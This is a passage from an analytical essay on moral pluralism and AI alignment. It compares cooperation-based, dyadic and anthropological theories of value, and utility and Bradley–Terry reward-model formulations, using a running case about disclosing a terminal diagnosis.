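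*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) describes seven of them. Helping relatives spreads the genes people share with them, and working as a group achieves what nobody could alone. People who trade favours risk meeting someone who takes and never gives, so they do well to help only those who help back. The theory therefore predicts that people will praise gratitude, repayment and revenge. Two people who want the same field can avoid a fight by displaying their strength and letting the weaker one defer (bravery and respect), dividing the field (fairness), or leaving it with whoever had it first (property).

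To add an eighth value, a researcher would have to find another kind of cooperation in game theory. Two of Haidt's foundations, care and purity, fail the same test. Care combines helping relatives, friends and strangers, which have different explanations. Purity fails because avoiding dirt is not in itself a way of cooperating.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, doubts that morality is only about cooperation. People care how others treat the dead, and when they are angry at a man for having sex with a pig, it isn't because he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues reply that corpses are a health hazard and that sexual morals may regulate cooperation over sex. Masturbation, for example, might seem shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate. They offer these explanations as hypotheses, but a theory flexible enough to cover such cases is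 hard to refute.

Researchers measure the seven values with a questionnaire, but the main cross-cultural test used ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed accounts of the societies they live in. Curry and colleagues chose 60 societies from six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of material. They collected 3,460 paragraphs, mostly about ethics and norms, and coded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. The behaviour was presented as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

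This is good evidence that none of these societies simply despises any of the seven values. But the 99.9% figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval and had no code for indifference. Two of the three coders had co-written the paper. The third, who didn't know the hypothesis, agreed with them only moderately on what to count (a kappa of 0.58), although no two coders disagreed on whether a behaviour was good or bad. The study also found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society. Curry and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to thin records, which is plausible, since they found more values in societies whose records had more paragraphs.

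In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies using automated text analysis. They built a dictionary of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and counted those words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the counts to predict which values a human coder would have found.

| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Machine, same 60 | Machine, all 256 |
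|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the machine also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness in dividing goods | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the paragraphs that humans had also coded, the machine flagged 579 as being about family values, and the humans agreed on 110. The machine also can't tell praise from condemnation. Alfano and colleagues argue that the true rates are probably similar in the original 60 societies and the rest, because moral words are about equally common in both. That's reasonable, but the words may also be equally common because ethnographers write alike.

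Their spot checks are more informative. The !Kung San of southern Africa "attach no value to fighting", according to one ethnographer, and their heroes are healers. Alfano and colleagues see such cases as competition between values, but the !Kung look more like a society that gets by without prizing bravery in a fight.

### Is it all harm?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think the concerns on these lists are all forms of a single concern, perceived harm. In their theory of dyadic morality, an act seems wrong to the extent that someone seems to be deliberately harming a vulnerable victim. An article in The Psychologist describes the two parties as a "thinking doer and vulnerable feeler". People are outraged when a chief executive kicks a baby, but not when a baby bites a chief executive. On this theory, people see disloyalty and impurity as wrong because they seem to cause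 harm.

The obvious objection is that people condemn acts that harm nobody. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward answered it in 2014 with experiments on such "harmless wrongs". They asked people whether the acts had victims, and those who had to answer quickly saw more victims. This suggests that people don't invent victims afterwards to justify their disgust, since that should take time. In other experiments, harmless wrongs brought ideas of harm to mind and made people see more suffering. Schein and Gray reported in 2015 that harm was the moral concern that came to mind most easily for both liberals and conservatives.

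Pluralists can cite a 1993 experiment in which Haidt and colleagues told 360 children and adults in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Most participants, apart from students at elite universities, treated the acts as moral matters. Among those who did, their feelings about an act predicted their judgments better than how harmful they thought it was. Curry and colleagues also object that people approve of harm in punishment and self-defence, so something besides harm has to explain when harm is wrong.

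Gray and Schein have probably shown that harm comes to mind in far more moral judgments than the foundations would suggest. But this doesn't mean that "avoid harm" is enough guidance for a developer. People can perceive harm to a soul, a nation or a family's honour, and the more broadly harm is defined, the more of the other foundations it includes. A Brahmin son who believes that getting a haircut would hurt his dead father and a Chicagoan who thinks this impossible can both say they oppose harm, though they disagree about whether the haircut causes any.

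Varshney and colleagues at IBM draw a more useful lesson from the dyadic theory, which holds that people disagree because they differ over who can act intentionally, who is vulnerable and what causes damage. The researchers therefore want alignment to fit its context. They also want models to give more weight to how the person on the receiving end sees things, who is the father in the diagnosis case.

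### What the lists pick out in the diagnosis case

The daughter's considerations land in different places on the four lists, and some don't land at all.

| Consideration | Three ethics | Relationships | Foundations | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her father may want to decide how to spend his last months | Autonomy | Hierarchy, if he heads the family | Missing unless liberty is on the list | Not a moral value in itself |
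| The news would fill him with dread | Autonomy | Unity | Care | Family |
| In her family, children carry such news | Community | Unity | Loyalty, authority | Family, group loyalty |
| He may want to prepare for death as his religion asks | Divinity | No clear place | Purity, at a stretch | Not yet explained |
| Hiding it means deceiving him | Autonomy, as a right to know | Depends on the relationship | No item | Not yet explained |

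Most surprisingly, none of the four lists has a separate item for honesty, one of the three words in "helpful, honest and harmless". Curry and colleagues name truth-telling among the things that their theory has yet to explain. A developer who replaced the three words with the seven kinds of cooperation would gain a great deal of guidance about families but lose the rule against lying.

The first row is almost as awkward. The philosopher David Wong asked Curry and colleagues where autonomy fits. They replied that people have many goals and that only the cooperative ones are moral. On that view, which many doctors would find backwards, the daughter's respect for her father is a moral matter, while his wish to run his own life is just one of his goals.

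Fiske's models are most useful for explaining her disagreement with her brother. Both siblings love and respect their father, so they might score the same on care and authority. But she may be treating him as the head of the family, from whom children don't keep secrets, while her brother treats him as its weakest member, whom the others should protect. In that case, they disagree about which relationship applies, and an assistant could ask about that directly.

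### What a list can justify

The lists have different uses in choosing topics for training data or written principles. Developers can use Shweder's three to check quickly whether a model's answers give any reasons besides harm and rights. They can use Fiske's four to hold an act fixed and vary the relationship, asking whether a daughter, a nurse and an insurer should all tell the father. Of these lists, the foundations have the questionnaire that has been tested most thoroughly across countries, though it should not be used to rank countries by purity. Curry's seven are the most likely to be topics that people almost anywhere would recognise, because the evidence for them extends well beyond people who fill in surveys.

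None of these lists is complete enough to justify leaving a topic out, so it makes sense to merge them. Overlap between topics does little harm until someone assigns them weights. The merged list would then count respect for parents four times, under community, hierarchy, authority and deference, and would hardly count honesty at all.

If a value is widespread, a developer has reason to expect that users will understand it and want the assistant to take it seriously, but whether it is right needs a separate argument. An article on the seven rules in ProSocial World (2018) comes close to treating widespread values as correct when it concludes that "everyone agrees" that cooperating is the right thing to do. But the same body of evidence includes plenty that few developers would want to teach. Taking revenge, which counts as reciprocity, is a prescribed duty in 48 of the 80 cultures with data.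 Going to war for one's group counts as loyalty. Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied in who could own what, and their examples of property include other people. Slavery was once common too, and the few people who criticized it then were right.

Societies that share the same values may still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that societies also differed on whether revenge came above group harmony. Their coding recorded only whether each value was present, so it could not test this impression.

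## Finding how a society orders its values: anthropological theories

Curry and colleagues argue that people almost everywhere recognise the same few moral values. If so, societies may differ mostly in how they rank those values. Anthropologists have tried to describe such rankings since the 1940s but still disagree about whether a society has a settled ranking.

### The Harvard study of five cultures

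Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable. From 1949 to 1955 he ran the Harvard Comparative Study of Values in Five Cultures. His team studied Navaho, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan communities in the same part of western New Mexico. All five lived in a similar environment, so land and climate could not easily explain the differences in their values.

To compare societies, Florence Kluckhohn assumed that every society has to answer the same five questions, each with three possible answers. She and Fred Strodtbeck published the fullest version of the scheme in 1961. They called a society's answers its value orientations.

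| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What are people like by nature? | Evil; mixed; good |
| How should people live with nature? | Submit to it; live in harmony with it; master it |
| Which time matters most? | Past; present; future |
| What is activity for? | Simply being; developing oneself; achieving things |
| Who comes first in relations between people? | The family line and its elders; the group of equals; the individual |

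Every society contains all three answers to each question, but societies rank them differently. The last question applies directly to the diagnosis case. A family that puts elders first might leave the decision to the father's older brother, one that puts the group first might expect the children to decide together, and one that puts the individual first would ask the father.

The team wrote some rich descriptions of the five communities, but anthropologists mostly remember the project as a failure because the team never found a good way to compare the five value systems. In *On Value*, the French anthropologist Louis Dumont (1980) blamed the scheme, because Florence Kluckhohn had ranked the answers to each question without relating the five questions to each other. If living in harmony with nature conflicts with loyalty to one's relatives, the scheme can't be used to predict which one a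 society will put first. Dumont also thought the questions came from White American, even Puritan, culture, so other societies could give their own answers but only to American questions.

He concluded that a thorough comparison is possible only between two value systems taken as wholes, a standard he admitted was unpalatable. A developer with users in 150 countries would have 11,175 pairs to compare, even if each country had only one value system.

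### Dumont's theory, step by step

Dumont started from structuralism, a school that analysed cultures as sets of paired opposites, such as male and female or raw and cooked. Structuralists usually treated the two sides of a pair as equals, but Dumont thought one side normally ranks higher. For example, many cultures rank the right hand above the left, and earlier scholars had seen this ranking as an arbitrary addition to the difference between the hands. Dumont argued that the hands are parts of a body and have different jobs in it, so people learn the difference and the ranking together.

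His next idea is *encompassment*, in which the higher side of a pair sometimes stands for both, as "man" can mean people in general and "goods" can include services. Anthropologists can therefore look for a ranking in a society's language and institutions without asking anyone what they prefer. *Between Reproduction and Freedom* (Joel Robbins, 2007) adds another sign of ranking. People work out their most valued ideas in more detail and develop lesser ones only as far as the higher ones allow. Robbins argues that liberty ranks above equality in liberal Western societies. People there have thought a lot about equality of opportunity, which leaves individuals free to end up different, and much less about equality of outcome, which they seriously pursue mainly inside the family.

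Dumont also held that every society has a *paramount value*, by which it ranks all the others. In his account of the Indian caste system, this value is purity, with Brahman priests at the top and "Untouchables" at the bottom. In the modern West, it is the individual. His theory is therefore monist about each society. Schwartz's is not monist in this way, because his respondents rank values by importance, which is not itself something they pursue in the way that Brahmans pursue purity.

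Dumont divided social life into *levels* to explain how a society can rank the priest above the king without the priest outranking him in every matter. The king defers to the priest in religious matters, but the priest obeys the king in matters of public order. Dumont called this a *reversal*, and he found the same arrangement in the late fifth-century writings of Pope Gelasius. The levels are also ranked, with religion above public order, so the priest remains superior overall even when he is taking orders from the king.

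People use the ranking of levels to decide what to do when two levels conflict. Robbins's example is the Western family, which can practise equality at home but has to give way when it conflicts directly with the individualist market.

Some people in a society may not accept its paramount value. Someone whom the caste system treats as impure has good reason to value purity less than a Brahman does. An anthropologist who infers values from the structure of a culture, without asking individuals what they think, can easily miss such dissent.

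### Weber's warring gods

The sociologist Max Weber described a less orderly arrangement decades earlier. He divided modern life into "value spheres", including the economic, political, aesthetic, erotic and intellectual. Each sphere has its own value, and people who take that value to its logical conclusion will want it to govern everything else. Weber compared the values to warring gods among whom people must choose. Dumont's paramount value provides roughly a higher standpoint that would settle such conflicts. Weber didn't rule out such a standpoint, but he thought the conflicts mattered more.

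Robbins uses both theories. He argues that where a society has settled how its values rank, people mostly follow routine and feel they are doing right. Where values are in open conflict, people become aware that they are choosing, and moral questions trouble them. Such a conflict can last a long time without anything having gone wrong. For generations, the Jains of Jaipur in India have venerated ascetics who try to live without any violence, while most Jains there have lived by the values of merchants.

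Robbins's *Religious Pluralism and Value Pluralism* gives the more familiar example of academics at a conference, who value both honesty and politeness but sometimes have to tell a colleague what they thought of a bad paper. A monist could say that honest criticism is always polite if the critic has first let go of any rivalry, or that honesty matters more than politeness at conferences. A pluralist would say that the critic has to give up some honesty or some politeness. Robbins asks when people live as monists and when they live as pluralists, rather than the philosophers' question of which view is right. His *Monism, pluralism and the structure of value relations* (2013) concludes that all societies have both monist and pluralist tendencies, and illustrates this with four ethnographic sketches of different combinations.

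That question seems more useful to a developer than whether a whole culture is monist or pluralist, because an assistant needs to know which conflicts its users regard as settled. But it can't replace the philosophers' question, since people may feel torn between two values that a monist could reconcile, or feel no conflict because custom has hidden a real loss.

### The Urapmin

Robbins's main case is the Urapmin, about 390 people in the West Sepik Province of Papua New Guinea. Western missionaries never worked among them directly. But in the late 1970s a Christian revival spread through the region, and within about a year the whole community had converted to charismatic Christianity, which centres on the gifts of the Holy Spirit. When Robbins arrived in 1991, he found that they worried about sin nearly all the time. They worried even about walking to their gardens, because they might covet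 a neighbour's crops on the way.

Robbins attributes this worry to two values, each held to be paramount. The older one is *relationalism*, the view that making and keeping relationships matters most in life. The Urapmin did this "lawfully" by honouring existing ties, for example by repaying gifts and gardening with their usual partners. They did it "wilfully" by pushing someone into a new tie, which meant neglecting old ones. People seemed pushy if they were too wilful and weak if they never were. The community settled this conflict between lawfulness and wilfulness by judging people on the number and quality of their relationships.

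The newer value is a Christian form of *individualism*. God will judge each person alone, so the most important thing is to become worthy of salvation. Wilfulness is now a sin because it leads to anger, and a good relationship can't make up for that sin. Even lawful gifts are suspect because, in such a small community, a gift to a sister is one that an in-law didn't get, and the in-law may be angry. Under the older morality, some anger was acceptable as part of having relationships, but under the newer one it is not. So a man who stays out of marriage negotiations to keep his heart calm is a good Christian, but by the older standard he is close to being a "rubbish" person, someone without relationships.

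Robbins thinks the newer value has not displaced the older one partly because the Urapmin still live by gardening and hunting and need each other for both. Their Christianity also offers little guidance on how to organise a society. In the West, markets and the state do much of this organising, but they barely reach the Urapmin.

*Ritual Pluralism and Value Pluralism* (Robbins, 2016) describes two rituals that give people a rest from this conflict. In a "Spirit disco", dancers circle inside the church at night until the Holy Spirit possesses some of them. They thrash about, sometimes for an hour, while the Spirit fights their sins, and then collapse. A person lying limp and alone on the church floor is, for that moment, a saved individual. One Urapmin told Robbins that people start sinning again once they leave the building. In the other ritual, a family sacrifices a pig to a nature spirit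 that is making someone ill, usually a child. The family offers the spirit a gift, as they would to a person, even though spirits are poor at returning gifts. This is relationalism at its fullest, and it makes the Urapmin uneasy because they suspect it is sinful.

The case is good evidence that two values can compete to rank everything else, with no levels to keep them apart. It is weaker evidence that this competition causes the worry. The Urapmin say they try so hard because Jesus may return at any moment, and that alone could make anyone anxious. Robbins points out that many other strict Protestants treat large parts of their lives, such as work, as routine. But a better comparison would be with Protestants who also expect the end at any moment but whose society is already individualist.

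Robbins (2015) reports in *Dumont's hierarchical dynamism* that some anthropologists also doubt that conversion to Christianity makes people individualists. They argue that Christianity isn't individualist, or that it fosters relationships at least as much as individualism.

### Value as something people make

For Dumont, values are part of a culture's structure. Nancy Munn and Terence Turner, anthropologists associated with the University of Chicago, started instead from what people do and argued that people create value by acting.

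Munn worked on Gawa, an island off Papua New Guinea whose people want to be famous on other islands. They win fame through *kula*, a system in which shell valuables pass from island to island. A Gawan can exchange garden produce for something more valuable, such as a canoe, exchange that for minor shells, and work up to shells that make him famous. If he eats the produce instead, he can't begin these exchanges. Gawans therefore associate eating one's own food with heaviness, and generosity with lightness.

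Turner, who worked among the Kayapo of the Amazon, adapted Marx's idea that a thing's value depends on the share of a society's total labour that goes into it. The Kayapo put most of their effort into raising and forming people, not making goods for sale. Others have put the most effort into elders, so elders have the highest value, and only they may perform certain kinds of chanting and oratory.

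Graeber built on both. He described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. He argued that if Americans spend 7% of their creative energy making cars, that is the ultimate measure of how important cars are to them. He added that money, shells and chanting represent the value of people's work and also motivate that work, because people want them.

This would give a researcher something to measure other than opinions, but effort is an unreliable guide to what people value. People spend a lot of energy commuting and filling in tax forms without valuing either highly. The daughter in the diagnosis case might spend ten minutes telling her father the truth and three months keeping it from him, but that wouldn't show that she valued secrecy more than honesty.

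A single measure of effort is also hard to reconcile with Paul Bohannan's account of the Tiv of Nigeria, whom he studied around 1950. The Tiv divided the things they exchanged into three spheres. The lowest contained everyday goods such as food, goats and tools. The next contained prestige goods such as cattle, slaves and brass rods, and the highest contained rights over people, especially rights to marry women. Tiv traded freely within a sphere, but exchanges between spheres raised moral questions. A man who traded food for brass rods had done well, while one who traded brass rods for food needed an excuse, such as hungry relatives. Tiv elders complained about colonial money, which could buy things from every sphere.

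The Tiv could say which sphere was higher without having an ordinary rate of exchange between them, so a ranking of values doesn't require a common scale. (Psychologists have since studied similar reactions in experiments on taboo trade-offs.)

### What each side cannot explain

Dumont has no theory of motivation, so he can describe how a culture ranks purity above power but can't explain why any particular person cares about purity. Graeber can explain why people work once they want money or fame, but not why they came to want those things, or why one person pursues money while another pursues academic standing. The usual explanation is that social structures shape what people want, but Graeber can't easily use it because he thinks structures are only patterns of action.

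Robbins offers a way to connect the two. He argues that people rarely realise any value fully in daily life, and that they become attached to a value partly through rituals that let them feel what fully realising it would be like. This idea goes back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that people in the heightened mood of a collective ritual come to care about whatever the ritual celebrates. The Spirit disco fits this account well. But the daughter and her brother presumably went to the same funerals and weddings, and they still disagree. Robbins answers that everyone absorbs several values and has to work out how to combine them. He is probably right, but if so, knowing a family's rituals won't help much in predicting what one member will decide.

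Critics have also accused Dumont of treating cultures as separate and unchanging. This is partly unfair, since he wrote at length about how individualism grew out of Christianity and how German ideas changed. The anthropologists Knut Rio and Olaf Smedal later defended a version of his theory in which ranking never stops, because a society's top values keep spreading into new areas, as the pursuit of profit often does today. Their version allows for change, but it still has trouble with people who belong to more than one culture. A woman in Toronto whose parents grew up in Chennai doesn't live inside one system of values, and she might well ask an AI assistant for advice.

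### Weights that depend on the setting

Dumont's reversals have a practical consequence for anyone who wants to give a model a list of values with weights. Let $v_i(a)$ be how well an answer $a$ serves value $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that value. The simplest rule adds them up:

$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(a)$$

Suppose the people of some society think that a doctor in a hospital should tell the patient first, but that relatives at home should consult the family first. Telling the patient scores 1 for his right to know and 0 for the family's role, and consulting the family scores the reverse. To match the hospital judgment, the right to know must have the larger weight. To match the judgment about the home, the family's role must. No fixed pair of weights can do both. The weights have to depend on the setting $s$:

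$$U(a, s) = \sum_i w_i(s) \, v_i(a)$$

If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 in the hospital and 0.3 and 0.7 at home, a developer who pools the data will get 0.5 and 0.5, which describes neither setting.

Psychologists can reach a similar formula from Schwartz's theory, in which a value's effect depends on its importance and on its relevance, which varies with the situation. Dumont adds that the settings themselves are ranked. If the daughter is sitting by her father's hospital bed when she writes to the assistant, she is in both settings at once, so it matters which takes precedence. In many Western countries the patient's rights usually do, while in some other places doctors have customarily told the family first.

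A reward model scores an answer together with the prompt, so it could avoid the mistake of using fixed weights and learn that honesty counts for more in some settings than in others. But it can learn this only if the prompts reveal the setting and the raters know what people in that setting expect. For example, a rater who sees only "Should I tell my father?" will probably imagine their own family.

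The theory could also fit any data, because whenever two judgments conflict, a developer could invent another setting to reconcile them. Researchers should therefore say which settings they expect to matter before they look at the answers.

Robbins's work suggests that an assistant should also find out whether the ranking is settled. If everyone in the daughter's family agrees that children carry such news, she may only want help doing it well. If she grew up with that custom but now believes that patients have a right to know, she is closer to the Urapmin. Telling her what people in "her culture" prefer would then be little help, because she needs help with a choice that neither set of values settles.

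### Appropriateness and social roles in AI design

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind and other institutions, similarly argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that an AI system should aim to behave appropriately, and that what is appropriate depends on the situation, people's roles and their culture. For example, a man may joke about his father's faults, but a friend who agrees too heartily gives offence. They think a single standard for all settings would produce a model that satisfies nobody, despite trying to please everyone.

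They imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing, that run on the same language model. The model could do either job in either app, but the user accepts one set of norms by tapping an icon. Communities could adjust their own systems in this way, within limits set by companies and governments. This works best when people choose a setting explicitly. The daughter's question probably wouldn't have its own icon, so a general assistant would have to ask her about her family or guess.

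In a later paper that compares the progress of society and technology to sewing a patchwork quilt, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take a position closer to Weber's than to Dumont's. They don't think a society needs to agree on how values rank, because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise can hold it together anyway. They use this to argue against what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that people reasoning under ideal conditions would end up with the same ethics. They propose four design principles instead: grounding behaviour in its context, letting communities customise their systems, continuing to adapt, and dividing authority among many centres.

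Their evidence is that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This doesn't refute the axiom, which is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed. But they mostly present rejecting the axiom as a practical choice, like choosing a geometry to suit a surface. That position is easier to defend, because developers have to release models before people resolve their disagreements about ethics.

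They go too far when they extend the point to facts, which they say depend on norms as culturally contingent as any others. Communities do differ in what evidence they accept, but whether the father's cancer is terminal doesn't depend on his community. An assistant might reasonably talk about his prognosis differently in different communities, but it should give the same prognosis in all of them.

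A follower of Dumont might add that Leibo and colleagues also have a paramount value, peaceful coexistence. They replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?", and they judge other arrangements largely by whether they keep conflict under control. They would probably call peaceful coexistence a precondition for pursuing any other value, though someone fighting a stable but unjust order might rank it lower. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their 2024 theory, where they note that people once considered slavery appropriate. A developer who trains a model to be appropriate therefore needs some other standard for judging the norms the model learns.

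Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, look more closely at how values relate to each other within one decision. They criticise Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, for treating the problem as listing viewpoints. Dumont made much the same complaint about the Harvard study. They propose a system of AI agents that represent social roles, drawing on three social theorists: George Herbert Mead on the expectations attached to roles, Jürgen Habermas on deliberation, and Pierre Bourdieu on power. Each role's description includes its obligations, the evidence it may use, its relation to other roles and when it should defer to someone else.

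Their example is a patient whose chronic pain is getting worse, who has a specialist appointment in six weeks and can't afford more time off work. One agent represents clinical safety, another the patient's interests, and a third the fair use of appointments. They have to answer each other's arguments before the system applies an explicit rule. Clinical risk can take priority if there are signs of possible harm, the patient's burdens influence the choice among acceptable options, and the clinic's policies limit those options. This is close to a ranking by levels, although the researchers don't cite Dumont. They haven't yet built or tested the system.

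The diagnosis case would be harder for such a system, because an agent speaking for the father would know only what his daughter had typed about him. Most families also have no written policy for deciding who tells a dying man the truth, whereas clinics have written policies on who gets an urgent appointment, which a designer can turn into a rule.

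## Putting several values on one scale: utility theory

A clinic can write down which of its values takes priority, but most people have no such rule. Economists don't need one, because they start from how a person ranks whole options, such as the answers an assistant might give. They then ask when a utility function, which assigns each option a single number, can represent that ranking. The theory matters for AI training because a reward model also gives every answer a single number.

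### When numbers can represent a ranking

Suppose the assistant could advise the daughter in the diagnosis case to do one of three things:

- **A:** tell her father plainly that his cancer is terminal;
- **B:** ask him first how much he wants to know;
- **C:** make a partial disclosure, for example that the illness is serious, without saying that it is terminal.

Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever she finds one option at least as good as a second and the second at least as good as a third, she also finds the first at least as good as the third. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough to guarantee a utility function, as the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* explain. Some options vary continuously, as sums of money do. For these, the economist Gerard Debreu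 proved in 1954 that a third condition is sufficient, *continuity*, which roughly means that tiny changes in an option never make a preference jump. (Someone who puts one value absolutely before another violates it.)

If the daughter prefers B to A and A to C, the function could assign B, A and C the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and −4, because only the order matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists used to identify utility with pleasure and held that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and made preference the basic notion instead. On the modern view, B has a higher utility because the daughter prefers it, and she may prefer it for several unrelated reasons. So a pluralist can have a utility function without accepting that only one thing matters.

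Pluralism makes the conditions harder to meet. Completeness fails if she can't compare two options. Transitivity can fail if different values decide different comparisons. Suppose she always prefers the option that does better on more of her values. A might beat B on honesty and custom, B might beat C on honesty and comfort, and C might beat A on custom and comfort. Her preferences would then go in a circle, and no set of numbers could represent them.

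The usual argument that such circles are irrational is the "money pump". A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap, and after three swaps will own the original stamp and be thirty cents poorer. The encyclopedia entry points out that this works only if, for each swap, some payment is small enough to be worth making. That condition is less obviously met in moral choices, where the daughter doesn't have to pay to change her mind, but a circle would still leave her with no best option.

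### Building the number from separate values

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard way to build a utility function from several values in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The simplest such function is the weighted sum from the hospital example. Its weights add up to 1, and each value gets a score from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best.

Keeney and Raiffa also worked out when a person's preferences fit this formula. The daughter might have to choose between two gambles. The first gives her a 50% chance of both full honesty and full family harmony, and a 50% chance of neither. The second gives her a 50% chance of honesty without harmony, and a 50% chance of harmony without honesty. Each value has the same chance in both gambles, so a weighted sum rates them equally. But she may prefer the first because she thinks harmony is worth little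 if it depends on a lie, and then no weights will make the sum fit her preferences. The formula fits only if her preferences satisfy *additive independence*, meaning that she cares only about the chances for each value taken separately.

To find the weight on honesty, an analyst offers her a choice between a guaranteed outcome with full honesty and no harmony, and a gamble that gives her both in full with probability $p$ and neither otherwise. The analyst adjusts $p$ until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at $p = 0.6$, the weight on honesty is 0.6. The analyst then does the same for harmony. If the two weights don't add up to 1, the formula needs an extra term that multiplies the two scores together.

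A weight found this way depends on the range of outcomes. If the worst outcome for honesty is a tactful omission instead of months of lies, honesty should get a smaller weight, even though the daughter cares about it as much as ever. This is a problem for a developer who wants to take weights from Schwartz's questionnaires, because people rate benevolence or tradition with no range of outcomes in mind.

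### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose someone has scored the three options for honesty and family harmony. With a weight of $w$ on honesty and $1 - w$ on harmony, the totals come out as follows:

| Option | Honesty | Harmony | Total at $w = 0.3$ | Total at $w = 0.6$ | Total at $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell plainly | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| B: ask first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
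| C: partial disclosure | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

A and B tie at $w = 0.6$. Below that B scores highest, and above it A does. C never scores highest, even though neither A nor B is better than C on both values, because C beats A only when $w$ is below 0.5 and beats B only when $w$ is above 0.7.

C loses because a mixture of the other two does better on average. An assistant that recommended A to three daughters in every eight and B to the other five would average 0.65 for honesty, the same as C, and 0.575 for harmony, which is higher than C's score. This might persuade a company with millions of users, but it's less persuasive to a single daughter, who will experience only one outcome.

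Other rules can select C. If she requires a score of at least 0.6 for honesty and then wants as much harmony as possible, she would choose C. C also wins narrowly if she multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with exponents of 0.7 for honesty and 0.3 for harmony. C then gets 0.582, B gets 0.576 and A gets 0.573. *MINT* (2026) describes a training method that picks the answer whose weaker score is highest. That would be B, whose weaker score is 0.5, and the model would learn to prefer B to A, whose weaker score is 0.2.

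So a developer who has settled on the values and their weights still has to choose a formula for combining them, and what a weight means depends on that formula. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports that evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum don't produce evenly spread compromises, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't necessarily lead to a choice halfway between two extremes.

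### The reward model as a utility function

Developers usually infer scores from raters' choices between answers, rather than asking anyone for weights. In 1938, Paul Samuelson similarly suggested that economics define preferences by choices, without reference to what goes on in people's minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists still treat preferences as mental evaluations. But they kept the idea that choices can reveal preferences.

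The Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models is the same as the binary logit model, which economists use to study choices between two alternatives (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Suppose a rater's impression of each answer is its true score $R$ plus random noise, and the rater picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If the noise is normally distributed, they follow a slightly different formula, the Thurstone–Mosteller model (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025). Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the scores have no natural zero.

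The gaps between scores do matter, however, which makes the formula more demanding than Debreu's theorem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Adding the gaps between scores multiplies the odds, so the formula requires odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. If only 55% of raters prefer A to C, the majority preferences are still transitive, but no scores will fit all three percentages exactly.

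The gaps measure how reliably people choose the same way, though they are easy to misread as strength of feeling. Nearly every rater will prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, while only 60% might agree on whether to tell a dying man the truth, so spelling could produce the larger gap.

A reward model scores the whole text of an answer, so it need not be a weighted sum and can rank C first if raters do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the reward model's main assumptions, which often fail in practice, as transitive preferences, a single underlying score, choices that depend only on score differences, and no differences between raters. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relaxes the single-score assumption with a version of the formula that allows two answers to be incomparable.

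### Can people balance moral values?

Some psychologists have doubted that people can put moral values on one scale. In Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while slower reasoning favours saving the most lives. Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested in 2012 that the alarm acts as an absolute demand that people can't weigh against anything else. If so, people would switch between extremes and never feel that a compromise is right.

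Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this on 1,745 American adults. Participants read about a war that one country is certain to win. That country could bomb the other side's civilians, which would end the war sooner and save soldiers drafted by both sides. Participants said what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then answered all 21 again, but now either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

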